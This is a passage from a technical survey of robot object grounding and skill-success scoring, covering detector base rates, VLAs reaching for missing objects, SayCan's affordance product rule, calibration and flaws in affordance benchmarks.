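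If the jug is there in 20% of searches, the probability that a detection is correct is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If it is there in only 5%, the probability falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%, even though the detector and its score are the same. A robot that looks on the counter where the owner keeps the jug is closer to the first case, while one that searches every shelf in the house is closer to the second, or worse.

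Paul and colleagues measured rates that can be used in the same calculation. They ran 100 queries in each of eight scanned apartments, and 30% of the queries named absent objects. Their best method for rejecting absent objects retrieved five candidate images by caption and then ran SAM 3 on each. It rejected 92.5% of absent objects, a false alarm rate of 7.5%, and found 63.8% of the objects that were present.

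| Method | Found when present | False alarms | Report is right, p = 20% | Report is right, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90% | 5% | 82% | 49% |
| Captions, then SAM 3 | 63.8% | 7.5% | at most 68% | at most 31% |
| Captions, then language model | 76.8% | 91.5% | at most 17% | at most 4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's rates and are not results it reports. They are upper limits because a search can also return the wrong object when the right one is present. In the last row, the probability is slightly lower after a report that the object was found than it was before the search. The study's precision of 93.6% for the SAM 3 method is much higher than the table suggests because 70% of the objects in its test were present.

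Visual checking also reduced the share of present objects found from 76.8% to 63.8%, so the robot would more often wrongly tell its owner that there was no jug. Giving the language model both the captions and SAM 3's scores found 78.3% of present objects but let more false alarms through, rejecting 77.5% of absent ones. For a robot that handles glass, the stricter method is probably the better default, since missing a jug usually leads only to another search.

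On a small wheeled robot in a university building, the stricter method found 18 of 21 objects and wrongly reported 1 of 15 absent objects as present. These results are encouraging, but 15 absent objects are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

### Robots that reach anyway

A VLA often has no object list or written plan to check, and it may act even when the object it needs is missing or has been replaced. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this by modifying LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped air. The arm also made nearly the same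 movement when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters.

Those individual examples don't show how often the problem occurs. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured its frequency for a VLA called π0.5 in 100 simulated scenes, each with several objects the arm could pick up. When the instruction named an object that was not there, the arm still reached for some object in 99% of the scenes and lifted one in 66%. An empty instruction produced almost the same result, so the presence of graspable objects seems to have been enough to start a grasp.

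Naming a different object that was visible worked much better. The arm reached the new target in 72% of scenes, compared with 74% for the original target. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found almost the opposite with the same kind of test. They changed the instruction to request another visible, reachable object and recorded which one the arm went for:

| Setting | Model | Newly requested object | Original object |
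|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Training data probably explains much of the disagreement. In many robot datasets, each scene always has the same target, so a model can learn the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes where several objects were plausible targets and only the instruction identified the right one. This apparently taught the model to take the named object, but not to stay still when that object was missing.

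Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features and could accurately recover the newly requested object. The models had encoded the new instruction but did not act on it. A monitor that reads only those features could therefore report "jug" while the arm moves towards the vase. It would be safer to detect the jug independently and check the arm's path against its location.

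It also helps to record which object the robot took, not just whether it succeeded. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) does this for a real robot, with a table that compares the requested drink with the one the robot picked up. If requests were split evenly between three drinks, a robot that always takes the Coke would succeed in a third of trials, and the success rate alone would not show why.

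### The right kind of object, but the wrong one

If a kitchen has two glass jugs, both pass every check that an object is a jug, so the robot can match the word "jug" in its plan to the wrong one with high confidence.

*OntoPlan*, from October 2026, gives an unusually clear view of this error because its scenes involve no cameras. The system uses GPT-4o to interpret the instruction and query a complete, correct symbolic description of a building. A classical planner then works out the steps. It failed 17 of 150 tasks:

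| Cause | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Matched a description to the wrong object or place | 13 |
| Left out part of the goal | 2 |
| Left out a restriction on how to do the task | 1 |
| Produced no valid goal | 1 |

In one task, the system chose dining_table_58 when the instruction referred to dining_table_57. In another, it took "the study" to mean a bedroom instead of the home office. All 149 plans that the system returned ran without violating a precondition, including those for 16 of the failed tasks, so a precondition check would have caught none of the wrong-object errors.

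Each scene size had 50 tasks, but seven of the 13 errors occurred in the largest scenes and three each in the small and medium ones. That makes sense, because the largest scenes had about three times as many objects as the medium ones and so more candidates for each description. But six of the errors came from a single building, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

The test also made the errors harder to avoid, because whenever the system asked a question, it received an automatic reply to make reasonable assumptions and continue. In a separate set of ten deliberately ambiguous tasks, the system reached the goal in one task with the automatic reply and in eight when a person answered its questions.

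VLAs struggle with this as well, especially when the instruction distinguishes two objects by position. Some scenes in InstructMove contain two objects of the same kind and a third that serves as a landmark, with instructions such as "pick the cup to the left of the plate". The four models that Zhao and colleagues tested reached the correct object in 36% to 51% of trials. A robot that ignored the position and always reached for one of the two would be correct in about 50%. Results were better for instructions based on colour, size, shape or material, where π0.5 reached the correct one of three similar objects in 81% of trials. That test used a different robot arm, so the comparison is only rough.

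### Four checks before the arm moves

The following order puts the cheapest check first. It assumes that the robot has an object list and a written plan.

The planner should write identifiers such as jug_1 instead of free text, and a program should reject any plan that contains an identifier missing from the object list. CHAIR scores errors with essentially the same comparison, so this check would catch those errors before the arm moves. A separate step needs to translate the owner's words, including synonyms, into identifiers, or the check will reject good plans.

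The program should also check that each object the owner asked for has a counterpart in the plan or is explicitly noted as missing. Otherwise, a plan that turns on the shower instead of the washing machine would pass. If the jug is not on the list, the robot should look for it before concluding that it doesn't exist.

**2. Confirm the object from a second view.** The robot moves its camera, takes a new picture of the stored location and runs the detector again. With the invented detector and a 5% prior, one detection meant a 49% chance that the jug was real. Two independent detections would raise this to about 94%.

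But two views of the same vase are not independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false alarm repeats in the second view 80% of the time and a correct detection repeats 95% of the time. The second detection then raises the probability that the detection is correct only from 49% to 53%. A picture from a clearly different angle or with a clearly different background is more useful than another from the same spot.

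The rule should require a detection in both views. If a detection in any view is enough, each added view makes a false alarm more likely. At a false alarm rate of 5% per view, five independent views would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Paul and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran SAM 3 on every stored image instead of five candidates, and the false alarm rate rose from 7.5% to 32%.

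The extra time is modest, at about 0.4 seconds per image for SAM 3 on their robot's older consumer graphics card. The query should be short, because the share of objects the method found was 17 percentage points lower with longer descriptions, such as "backpack by the couch".

**3. Testing for rivals.** The detector should receive the names of other things that might be there, not just "jug". The robot's object list already supplies many of them, so this version of the method that Zhang and colleagues tested takes little extra work. For example, a region might score 0.46 for "jug" when that is the only name in the query, but 0.58 for "vase" and 0.21 for "jug" when "vase" and "toaster" are added (invented scores). The robot should then not treat the region as the jug. If the vase is missing from the list, a language model could suggest objects that people commonly confuse with jugs.

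Current detectors may not be good enough to check for a distinguishing part, such as the jug's handle. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested three detectors on 452 pairs of images, one original and one with an essential part edited out. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.64 or less, meaning that a randomly chosen original scored higher than a randomly chosen edited image at most 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

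The robot also has to check whether more than one object of the same kind fits the owner's description, which a program can do by counting the matches on the list. If two jugs fit, the robot should ask which one the owner meant, because a higher detector score for one jug is not evidence that the owner meant that one.

**4. Record the binding.** Once the jug has passed, the robot should store which object it chose and why. A record might look like this (all values are invented):

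```
{name: jug_1, request: "the glass jug", map_object: 17,
 position: [1.42, 0.35, 0.98], seen: [10:41:07, 10:41:12],
 scores: {jug: 0.71, vase: 0.18}, other_jugs: none,
 images: [view_412, view_415]}
```

A cautious system may require more than two matching observations before it creates this record. The controller should then take its target from the record instead of searching for "jug" again, since a new search could return the vase. If the arm still lifts the vase, an engineer can check the two stored images to see whether the binding was wrong or the gripper missed.

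## Scoring whether a skill can succeed in the present scene

Even when the plan is bound to the correct jug, the arm may be unable to lift it from where the robot is standing. Many planners therefore also use affordance scores to estimate whether each skill would succeed. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) brought this idea into planning with language models through a system called SayCan.

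In the SayCan paper's example, a person who has spilled a drink asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen has none or the robot can't operate one. SayCan limits the model to a fixed list of skills and weights each skill by its chance of working in the current scene.

### The product rule

SayCan chooses each step of a plan from a set list of skills. The system gives its language model the instruction and the steps chosen so far. The probability that the model assigns to a skill's description as the next line of text is that skill's usefulness, U. A separate value function takes the camera image and estimates S, the probability that the skill will succeed now. The robot runs the skill with the largest product, U × S.

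The product comes from splitting the chance of progress into two cases:

P(progress) = P(progress | skill succeeds) × S + P(progress | skill fails) × (1 − S)

Ahn and colleagues set the probability of progress to U when the skill succeeds and to zero when it fails, which leaves U × S. This relies on assumptions that may not hold in a real kitchen:

- A failed skill achieves nothing, and the rule also treats it as costing nothing. A grasp that knocks the jug off the counter counts the same as one that closes on air.
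- Usefulness depends only on the text. The language model doesn't see the scene, so U is the same whether the jug is empty or full.
- The probability of a sentence measures how useful the step is. In practice, wording matters too. The researchers warn that a misspelled name, or "a" in place of "an", can distort the scores, and so can a prompt whose examples are all about apples.

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the total reward that a robot will collect from its current state. SayCan's training gives a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if the skill succeeded and 0 if it did not. With no discount for time, the expected reward is

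1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

so the value function can serve as an affordance score. It is also specific to the robot, because a weaker gripper would earn less reward from the same jug. In SayCan's tests, however, the value functions for grasping came from reinforcement learning in simulation, while a different policy moved the arm. That policy had learned by imitating people, and it succeeded more often. The score and the movement therefore came from two different policies.

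The whole system runs as a loop:

1. The language model scores every skill description, given the instruction and the steps so far.
2. The affordance functions score every skill in the current state.
3. The system multiplies the two scores and selects the skill with the largest product.
4. The robot runs that skill, and the system adds its description to the text.
5. The loop repeats until "done" has the largest product.

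### Scoring the jug

Suppose the robot is facing an empty stretch of counter and the jug is out of view. With invented scores, the first step might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up jug | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find jug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The language model scores picking up the jug higher than finding it, but the low success score for picking up gives "find jug" the higher product. If a reflection that looks like the jug causes the value function to return 0.70 instead of 0.10, the product for picking up rises to 0.42 and the robot grasps at nothing. The robot switches to picking up once the success score passes 0.45, because 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, the product for "find jug".

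A correct success score may not be enough either. If the language model assigns 0.95 to "pick up jug" and 0.05 to "find jug", and the value function gives them success chances of 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.095 and 0.045. The robot then tries to pick up a jug that isn't there.

SayCan's scores were also less like probabilities than the derivation suggests. The raw values for grasping mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.5, so Ahn and colleagues stretched that range by hand to run from 0 to 1:

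S = (raw value − 0.2) / 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1

Under this rule, a raw value of 0.23 becomes 0.10 and 0.41 becomes 0.70, which determines whether the robot in the example searches or grasps. "Done" had a fixed score of 0.1 so that it would be chosen when nothing else was feasible. The "find" skill drove the robot to a location that the system assumed it already knew. Its score depended on distance, so "find jug" could still have scored highly if the jug had already broken.

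The loop also has trouble after a failed grasp. Step 4 adds "pick up jug" to the text whether or not the gripper holds anything, so the language model is likely to propose carrying the jug to the cupboard next. The paper's list of settings fixes the success score for putting an object down at 1.0, on the grounds that the language model already predicts that placing comes after picking up, though another passage says the score depended on the gripper's state. With the fixed score, the robot could open an empty gripper in the cupboard and finish. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, addressed this by adding feedback from success detectors, scene descriptions or people to the model's text.

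### What SayCan achieved

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with a mobile robot, 15 objects and the language model PaLM. Three people judged each result, and two had to agree that it was a success. The table shows the results in a mock kitchen, along with those for a version that used only the language model's scores.

| Type of instruction | Number | Planned | Executed | Planned without value functions |
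|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Abstract nouns ("a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Structured wording | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Depends on the current state | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 67% |

The value functions helped most on tasks that depended on the current state, where the same request, such as putting a Coke on the counter, started from different stages of completion. Correct plans on these tasks rose from two to seven out of 11, a large gain but from a small sample. The researchers attribute the four remaining failures mainly to wrong affordance scores. Across all tasks, 65% of the errors came from the language model and 35% from the affordance scores.

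The overall gain of 17 percentage points probably overstates the benefit of the value functions a little. Another version without them let the language model write each step freely, then matched the step to the nearest skill. That version planned 74% of the tasks correctly, so the gain over it was only 10 points.

In a real office kitchen, SayCan planned 81% of the tasks correctly and executed 60%. Execution fell much further than planning, which suggests that the skills transferred less well than the system's ability to choose between them. The gap between planning and execution was wider in a separate test with drawers, where the system planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only a third.

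PaLM dates from 2022, and a current language model would probably make fewer language errors. The affordance scores would then account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Even perfect scores can mislead a planner

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) gave SayCan a perfect affordance oracle, a program that reads the simulator's true state and reports whether each action is possible. They then made a noisy version that was wrong 6% of the time. The tests covered 100 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and six tasks, each in two scenes, on a four-legged, one-armed Spot robot.

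| Planner | Correct, VirtualHome | Executable, VirtualHome | Correct, Spot | Executable, Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without affordance scores | 38.15% | 72.52% | 16.67% | 41.64% |
| SayCan, perfect oracle | 28.89% | 100% | 28.33% | 83.33% |
| SayCan, noisy oracle | 22.59% | 97.33% | 16.67% | 66.67% |
| CAPE, best version | 49.63% | 96.29% | 50.00% | 100% |

The noise clearly hurt performance, but its 6% rate doesn't match SayCan's own rate of scoring errors. Raman and colleagues got 6% by multiplying SayCan's 16% planning failure rate by the 35% of those failures due to affordances. The result is the proportion of instructions that failed because of affordance errors, not the proportion of individual scores that were wrong. In VirtualHome, their SayCan scored up to 1,500 actions at every step, so a 6% error rate could mean about 90 wrong scores per step.

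More surprisingly, SayCan with a perfect oracle did worse in VirtualHome than a language model with no affordance scores. All of SayCan's plans could run, but fewer than a third completed the task. The researchers explain that the oracle "funnels" the planner towards whatever is possible now. If the useful action is blocked, the step that would unblock it may have a low usefulness score, so the planner chooses an irrelevant action that is possible.

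CAPE (Corrective Actions from Precondition Errors) lets the language model propose a step and then checks the step's preconditions. If the robot is holding the jug when the model proposes opening the cupboard, the system reports that its hand is not free and asks for a corrective action. The model can then propose putting the jug down. This seems a better use of the same information than a score of zero, which rules out a step without indicating what would make it possible.

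The comparison has some weaknesses. Annotators often disagreed about which plans were correct, the Spot test had only 12 combinations of task and scene, and the language models were from 2022. VirtualHome has more than 50,000 combinations of action and object, too many to score at every step, so the researchers first had to narrow SayCan's list. CAPE relies on hand-written preconditions and an accurate record of the current state.

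### Looking more than one step ahead

SayCan scores only the next skill. At the start, the robot could succeed at either picking up the jug or opening the cupboard, so accurate scores don't stop it from picking up the jug even when it should open the cupboard first.

A planner can avoid this by scoring a whole sequence, using the state it expects after each step. In a made-up example, opening the cupboard, picking up the jug and placing it might have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, for a product of 0.73. If the robot picks up the jug first, its predicted chance of then opening the cupboard is zero, so that sequence scores zero. However, every score after the first depends on a predicted state instead of a camera image.

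*Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches on a simulated tabletop. One of them, Text2Motion, scores whole sequences of skills. The paper's system, BLADE, uses a language model to write preconditions and effects for each skill, and trains classifiers to detect from camera data whether each condition holds. A classical planner then finds a sequence of skills, and the robot replans after each one.

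| Planner | Abstract goal | Obstacle in the way | Hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| Text2Motion, learned classifiers | 58% | 0% | 13% |
| BLADE, learned classifiers | 68% | 27% | 76% |
| BLADE, true facts from the simulator | 76% | 57% | 70% |

Scoring whole sequences more than doubled success on abstract goals, such as putting all the blocks in a closed drawer, but it hardly helped when something blocked the way. BLADE has an explicit precondition that nothing blocks a door, so its planner can add a step to move the obstacle. Its success on those tasks fell from 57% to 27% when classifiers had to infer the state of the scene from camera data, so the preconditions' usefulness depended on the classifiers' accuracy. People also had to supply the list of conditions BLADE could use.

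### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

The product rule compares scores across skills, so an inflated score for one skill can change the robot's choice even if every other score is right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard definition of a calibrated score:

P(success | score = c) = c, for every value of c

Of the attempts that score 0.8, 80% should succeed. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an engineer groups attempts by score, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In an invented example, a robot gives 80 attempts a score of 0.9, and 56 of them succeed. It gives another 20 attempts a score of 0.2, and four succeed. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

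A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for choosing. If 90% of attempts succeed, a program that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell failures from successes. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *VLAConf* with simulated tasks and the VLA π0.5. The Brier score in their results is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). The last column gives the probability that a failed attempt is scored as riskier than a successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

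| Method | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Separates failures from successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the VLA's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf estimates how familiar the current situation is from successful demonstrations. A small network learns to predict random labels of +1 or −1 attached to those demonstrations. If a situation appears n times in the demonstrations, the network's best prediction is the average of n random labels, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to attempts with known outcomes, converts this signal into a probability of success.

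The results on a real robot arm were weaker than the simulated ones. Over 151 attempts at three tasks, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's final success rate would have scored better, at about 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those rates were known only after the attempts, but the comparison still gives little reason to trust VLAConf's probabilities for individual attempts.

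Delay can also make a success score wrong. The camera, model and controller together typically take 100 to 300 milliseconds in current VLAs. Omidi, Leva and Vaughan (2026), in *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing*, tested the effect with an arm catching a golf ball as it rolled down a board, delaying the arm by 0.2 seconds in some trials. On 35 delayed attempts that an ordinary success model had scored at 0.8 or higher, the average prediction was 99% success, but the arm caught only 22 balls (63%). Without the delay, the model's predictions were accurate.

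Their alternative estimates

G(z, τ) = P(task succeeds | the state is z now and the skill starts after a delay τ)

and chooses the skill and its starting time together. It predicted 56% for the same 35 attempts. In a simulation with a sliding puck, it reduced the ECE for one of the skills from 0.239 to 0.009, but raised task success over the other learned planners by only about 3 to 6 percentage points at delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Predicting where the ball would be after the delay and then applying the ordinary model also worked well on the real arm. For a jug standing still, the delay hardly matters. It would matter if the jug were rolling or if someone were about to pick it up.

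### How newer systems estimate what a robot can do

In recent papers, SayCan's exact formula appears mostly as a baseline. Many current systems use a VLM to interpret the scene and choose the steps, and a VLA to carry them out. This removes the fixed skill list, since a VLA accepts any instruction, but it also means that nobody has a list of what the robot can do. The VLA's own outputs may not help predict whether it will succeed. Huang and colleagues point out that models such as π0.5 produce continuous movements without the token probabilities that earlier confidence methods used. Where those probabilities exist, they describe only the next movement. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) argues for calibrating them on the outcomes of whole tasks, because success depends on the entire sequence of decisions.

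A planner can learn from earlier attempts which skills will succeed in a scene. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes LITEN, a system in which GPT-5 mini writes the steps and π0.5 carries them out. After each attempt, a VLM judges whether each step succeeded and, if not, describes what happened and suggests why. The planner receives these notes before its next attempt. In one task, it learned that a sponge was too wide for the gripper. Success rose over five attempts, while a version without feedback hardly ever completed a task.

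LITEN still had trouble with steps that affected each other. In one run, the robot put a cylinder on the sponge and then added an egg, which knocked the cylinder off, so the task failed even though each step had succeeded. The method also has to fail in order to learn, which is unacceptable when failure is dangerous, as with a jug of boiling water.

Other systems request help when a score is uncertain. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (Siva, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents A4D, a classifier that places an image on a line between a description such as "movable" and its opposite. It converts the position to a calibrated probability and queries a larger VLM if the probability falls in a middle range, such as 0.1 to 0.9 for an error tolerance of 0.1. The classifier takes 22 milliseconds, compared with about 2.6 seconds for GPT-5.4 at medium effort, but its accuracy drops to about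 60% on kinds of affordance it wasn't trained on. It also predicts only whether an object is movable in general, not whether a particular robot arm can move it now.

Huang and colleagues tested requests for help during a task. In 300 simulated attempts, handing control briefly to an expert policy in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in a random 9% of attempts raised it only to 89.7%. But the researchers chose which attempts to help after examining complete recordings, and a robot in use would have to decide without knowing how the attempt would develop.

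The word "affordance" has another meaning in current computer vision. *Affordance Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for a map that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 to show where to interact with an object. A value of 0.9 on the jug's handle means that the handle is a good place to grip, not that the robot has a 90% chance of lifting the jug.

### A skill can succeed and still cause harm

None of these scores measures safety. SayCan's reward is 1 if the skill succeeds, so a robot that tilts a jug of hot water while putting it in the cupboard earns full reward if the jug ends up on the shelf, even if the water spills onto someone's feet. Ahn and colleagues asked raters to mark unsafe attempts, such as those in which the robot hit its surroundings, and removed them from the data used for imitation. That may make the movements safer, but the score used to select the skill still doesn't account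 for harm.

Multiplying by a third probability, the chance of no injury, would not necessarily fix this. In an invented example, placing the full jug has a usefulness of 0.70 and a success score of 0.95, while asking the owner has 0.10 and 1.00. The products are 0.665 and 0.10. If placing the jug has a 30% chance of scalding someone, multiplying its score by the 70% chance of no injury gives 0.466, which is still higher than 0.10, so the robot places the jug. A separate limit, such as excluding any skill with more than a one in 10,000 chance of a scald, would stop it.

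Such a limit needs its own estimate of harm, which can't be derived from a record of which attempts succeeded. A low success score doesn't make a skill safe, because a failed grasp can break the jug. For a robot that handles glass or hot liquids, it therefore seems better to check for harm before comparing the products, and to treat missing information, such as whether the jug is full, as a reason not to start.

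## Finding what goes wrong in affordance judgements

An affordance score is a single number, so when a robot wrongly judges that it can lift a jug, a tester can't tell from the score what caused the mistake. SayCan learned its value functions from attempts at each skill, but many newer planners ask a VLM what the robot can do with an object. Answering correctly takes at least four steps, and a tester can isolate each one by supplying the correct answers to the others.

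| Step | Jug example | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Find the part to act on | The handle, not the rim | State the task and ask the model to point to the part |
| Know what the part does | A cupboard door pulls open | Name the part and ask for the action |
| Check that this robot can do it | The jug is wider than the gripper opens | Fix the part and action, and change the gripper |
| Check that the object's present state allows it | The jug is full of hot water | Fix everything else, and change the contents |

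If accuracy jumps when the tester supplies the answer to one step, that step was probably the weak one, unless the answer also reveals the answer to the next step.

### Choosing the part

*Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (Sattigeri, September 2026) tested the first two steps on computer-generated images of 19 objects with moving parts, such as cameras, ovens and refrigerators. The answer key listed one part per object, and the correct action was "pull" for ten, "push" for eight and "lift" for one. Eight VLMs saw the same images with three prompts. The first, an open prompt, let the model choose the part and pick one of five actions. The second named the part and offered the same five actions, and the third named the part and asked for a description in ordinary prose.

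| Model | Model chooses the part | Prompt names the part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5 | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.8% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.8% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.8% | 89.5% |
| Always answer "pull" | 52.6% | 52.6% |

With the open prompt, every model did worse than a program that answers "pull" without looking at the image. "Push" was the correct answer 64 times, but the models gave it only once. The outputs suggest that the models were answering for the wrong part of the object, rather than lacking knowledge of the action. When asked about a camera, for example, they described picking it up by the body and never mentioned the button. Once the prompt named the button, seven of the eight models answered "push" for all eight objects,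 and the other did so for seven. In free prose, they described pressing for six to eight of the eight objects.

Sattigeri concludes that the models mostly failed to find the right part, though they knew what to do with it. But the low scores are partly due to the open prompt, which was ambiguous. Picking up a camera is sensible for a robot, and it counted as wrong only because the answer key listed the button. A household robot normally has a task, such as turning the camera on, which narrows the choice of part.

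The sample is also too small to rank the eight models reliably, though the improvement across all of them is convincing. Each object is worth about five percentage points, so GPT-5 mini, at 68.4%, got only three more answers right than it would have by always saying "pull".

The study reports two errors in its own measurements, both of which had produced believable numbers. The first was in a separate task, where models pointed to where a robot should grasp, and a point counted as a hit if it fell within 15% of the image diagonal from the correct one. Because the objects were near the centre of the images, always choosing the exact centre scored 92.9% on the 28 photographs and 94.7% on the 19 generated images. Four models scored 100% on the photographs, but by average distance from the correct point, only three of the eight clearly beat the centre point, and none did on the generated images.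 The second error was in the answer key, where a rule inferred each action from how the part moves. The rule was wrong for four of the 19 objects, and labelled a keyboard key "pull". The final answer key uses the dataset's own part categories instead.

### When the name gives away the action

Naming a part tells the model both where to look and what kind of thing the part is. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, separated these two kinds of information, using the same 19 objects and three older OpenAI models.

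| Information supplied with the image | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| Object's name | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| Object's name, part's location | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| Object's name, part's name | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Object's name, part's name and location | 84% | 68% | 89% |
| All of the above, plus how the part moves | 68% | 53% | 79% |
| Always answer "pull" | 53% | 53% | 53% |

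When given only the part's location, the models repeated it almost exactly but still did no better than always answering "pull". The part's name helped much more, but the names were categories such as "slider button" and "hinge door". Every part in a category had the same correct action, so a model could get "push" from the word "button" without using the image.

To check this, Sattigeri ran the prompts again without images. With the part named, GPT-5's score rose from 13 correct answers to 17. But with both the name and the location, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 16 to nine, so the image seems to have mattered for that model.

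Naming the part helped in both studies, but GroundBench weakens the first study's explanation, since much of the gain may come from matching words to actions. The size of the gain also differed between the studies. With the part named, GPT-5 got 18 of the 19 objects right in the first study and 13 in the second. The second study offered eleven actions instead of five and also asked for the part and its location, which may explain the drop. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may also have played a role.

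GroundBench partly addresses the ambiguity of the open prompt with an alternative score that accepts any annotated part paired with its correct action. Pulling a washing machine's door counts as correct under this score, even if the answer key lists a button. The three models still scored 5% to 21% when given only the object's name. However, a camera's body is presumably not one of the accepted parts, so picking up the camera would still be marked wrong. Stating a goal for each object would be a cleaner test, which Sattigeri leaves for later work.

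Another test named a different part of the same object that needed a different action. The models gave the correct action for the new part in 66%, 84% and 86% of 74 cases. They did much worse in the nine cases where the answer changed from "push" to "lift", getting three, two and none right. GPT-5 hardly ever answered "lift" in any test, so its failure may reflect a bias against that label.

### Checking a benchmark with constant answers

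A program that gives the same answer for every image is a useful check on any affordance benchmark, because its score can't come from understanding the object. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested VLMs released up to the first half of 2025 on object properties, affordances and physical constraints. For affordances, the models had to list everything a robot or person could do with each of 115 kinds of household object. The best model, Llama 4 Scout, named at least one listed affordance in 40.9% of cases on average, and most models scored below 30%. When the answer had to include every listed affordance, nearly all scores fell to zero.

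Those zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. A single annotator listed up to three common uses for each kind of object. In the photographs taken with a robot, the most frequent label was "act as weight". A model could list several sensible uses for an object and still fail because it left that one out.

The benchmark's property questions concern the fourth step, the object's present state. One is whether an object contains something or is empty, which the robot needs to know before it tilts the jug. On 679 everyday photographs, the best score for a direct question was 35.3%. Annotators labelled 36.7% of the photographs "contains", so always giving that answer would have scored higher. They labelled another 41% "not applicable" or "don't know", which the prompt did not offer as options. If those photographs counted towards the score, even a perfect model could not have exceeded 59%.

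The 53 constraint questions about the robot photographs have a different problem. They ask whether an action is possible, such as putting a ball in an upside-down pen holder, and the correct answer is always no. The best model scored only 24.5%, so the models weren't exploiting this, but questions that all have the same answer can't be used to identify a robot that refuses every task.

Before trusting an affordance score, a tester should calculate the score from always giving the most common answer or, if the task is to point, from always pointing to the centre of the image. Running the questions without images is also cheap, as GroundBench's 342 such predictions cost $1.06.

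### Robots with different bodies

People and robots can't always use the same part of an object. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (Yaseen, Thill and Raja, 2026) took places where people had judged that a hand could grasp an object and tested them in simulation with two grippers on the same arm. One gripper opens to 85 millimetres and the other to 140. By the study's size rule, both can grasp a soup can 68 millimetres wide, only the larger can grasp a coffee can 102 millimetres wide, and neither can grasp a pitcher that measures 149 by 145 millimetres. The rule seems to consider only the pitcher's body, so a robot might still lift it by the handle.

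The researchers also trained a network to predict which places would work. Giving it the robot's dimensions raised the overlap between predicted and correct regions by only 1.18 percentage points, perhaps because the two robots differed only in how far the gripper opened. Training data mattered more. A network trained on the small gripper did poorly at predicting where the large one could wrap around an object, because its training data included few successful grasps of that kind. To judge whether a gripper fits around a jug, comparing their measured widths may be more reliable than asking a model. In *Know Your Body* (2026), a VLM can look up facts about its robot's body before it proposes a movement.

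In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot was a cylinder half a metre tall that could move across the floor and do one thing, such as scoop, push or cut. The models' answers rarely included an affordance that a robot lacked, but they omitted many that it had. The best average F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error, was 0.5 out of 1.

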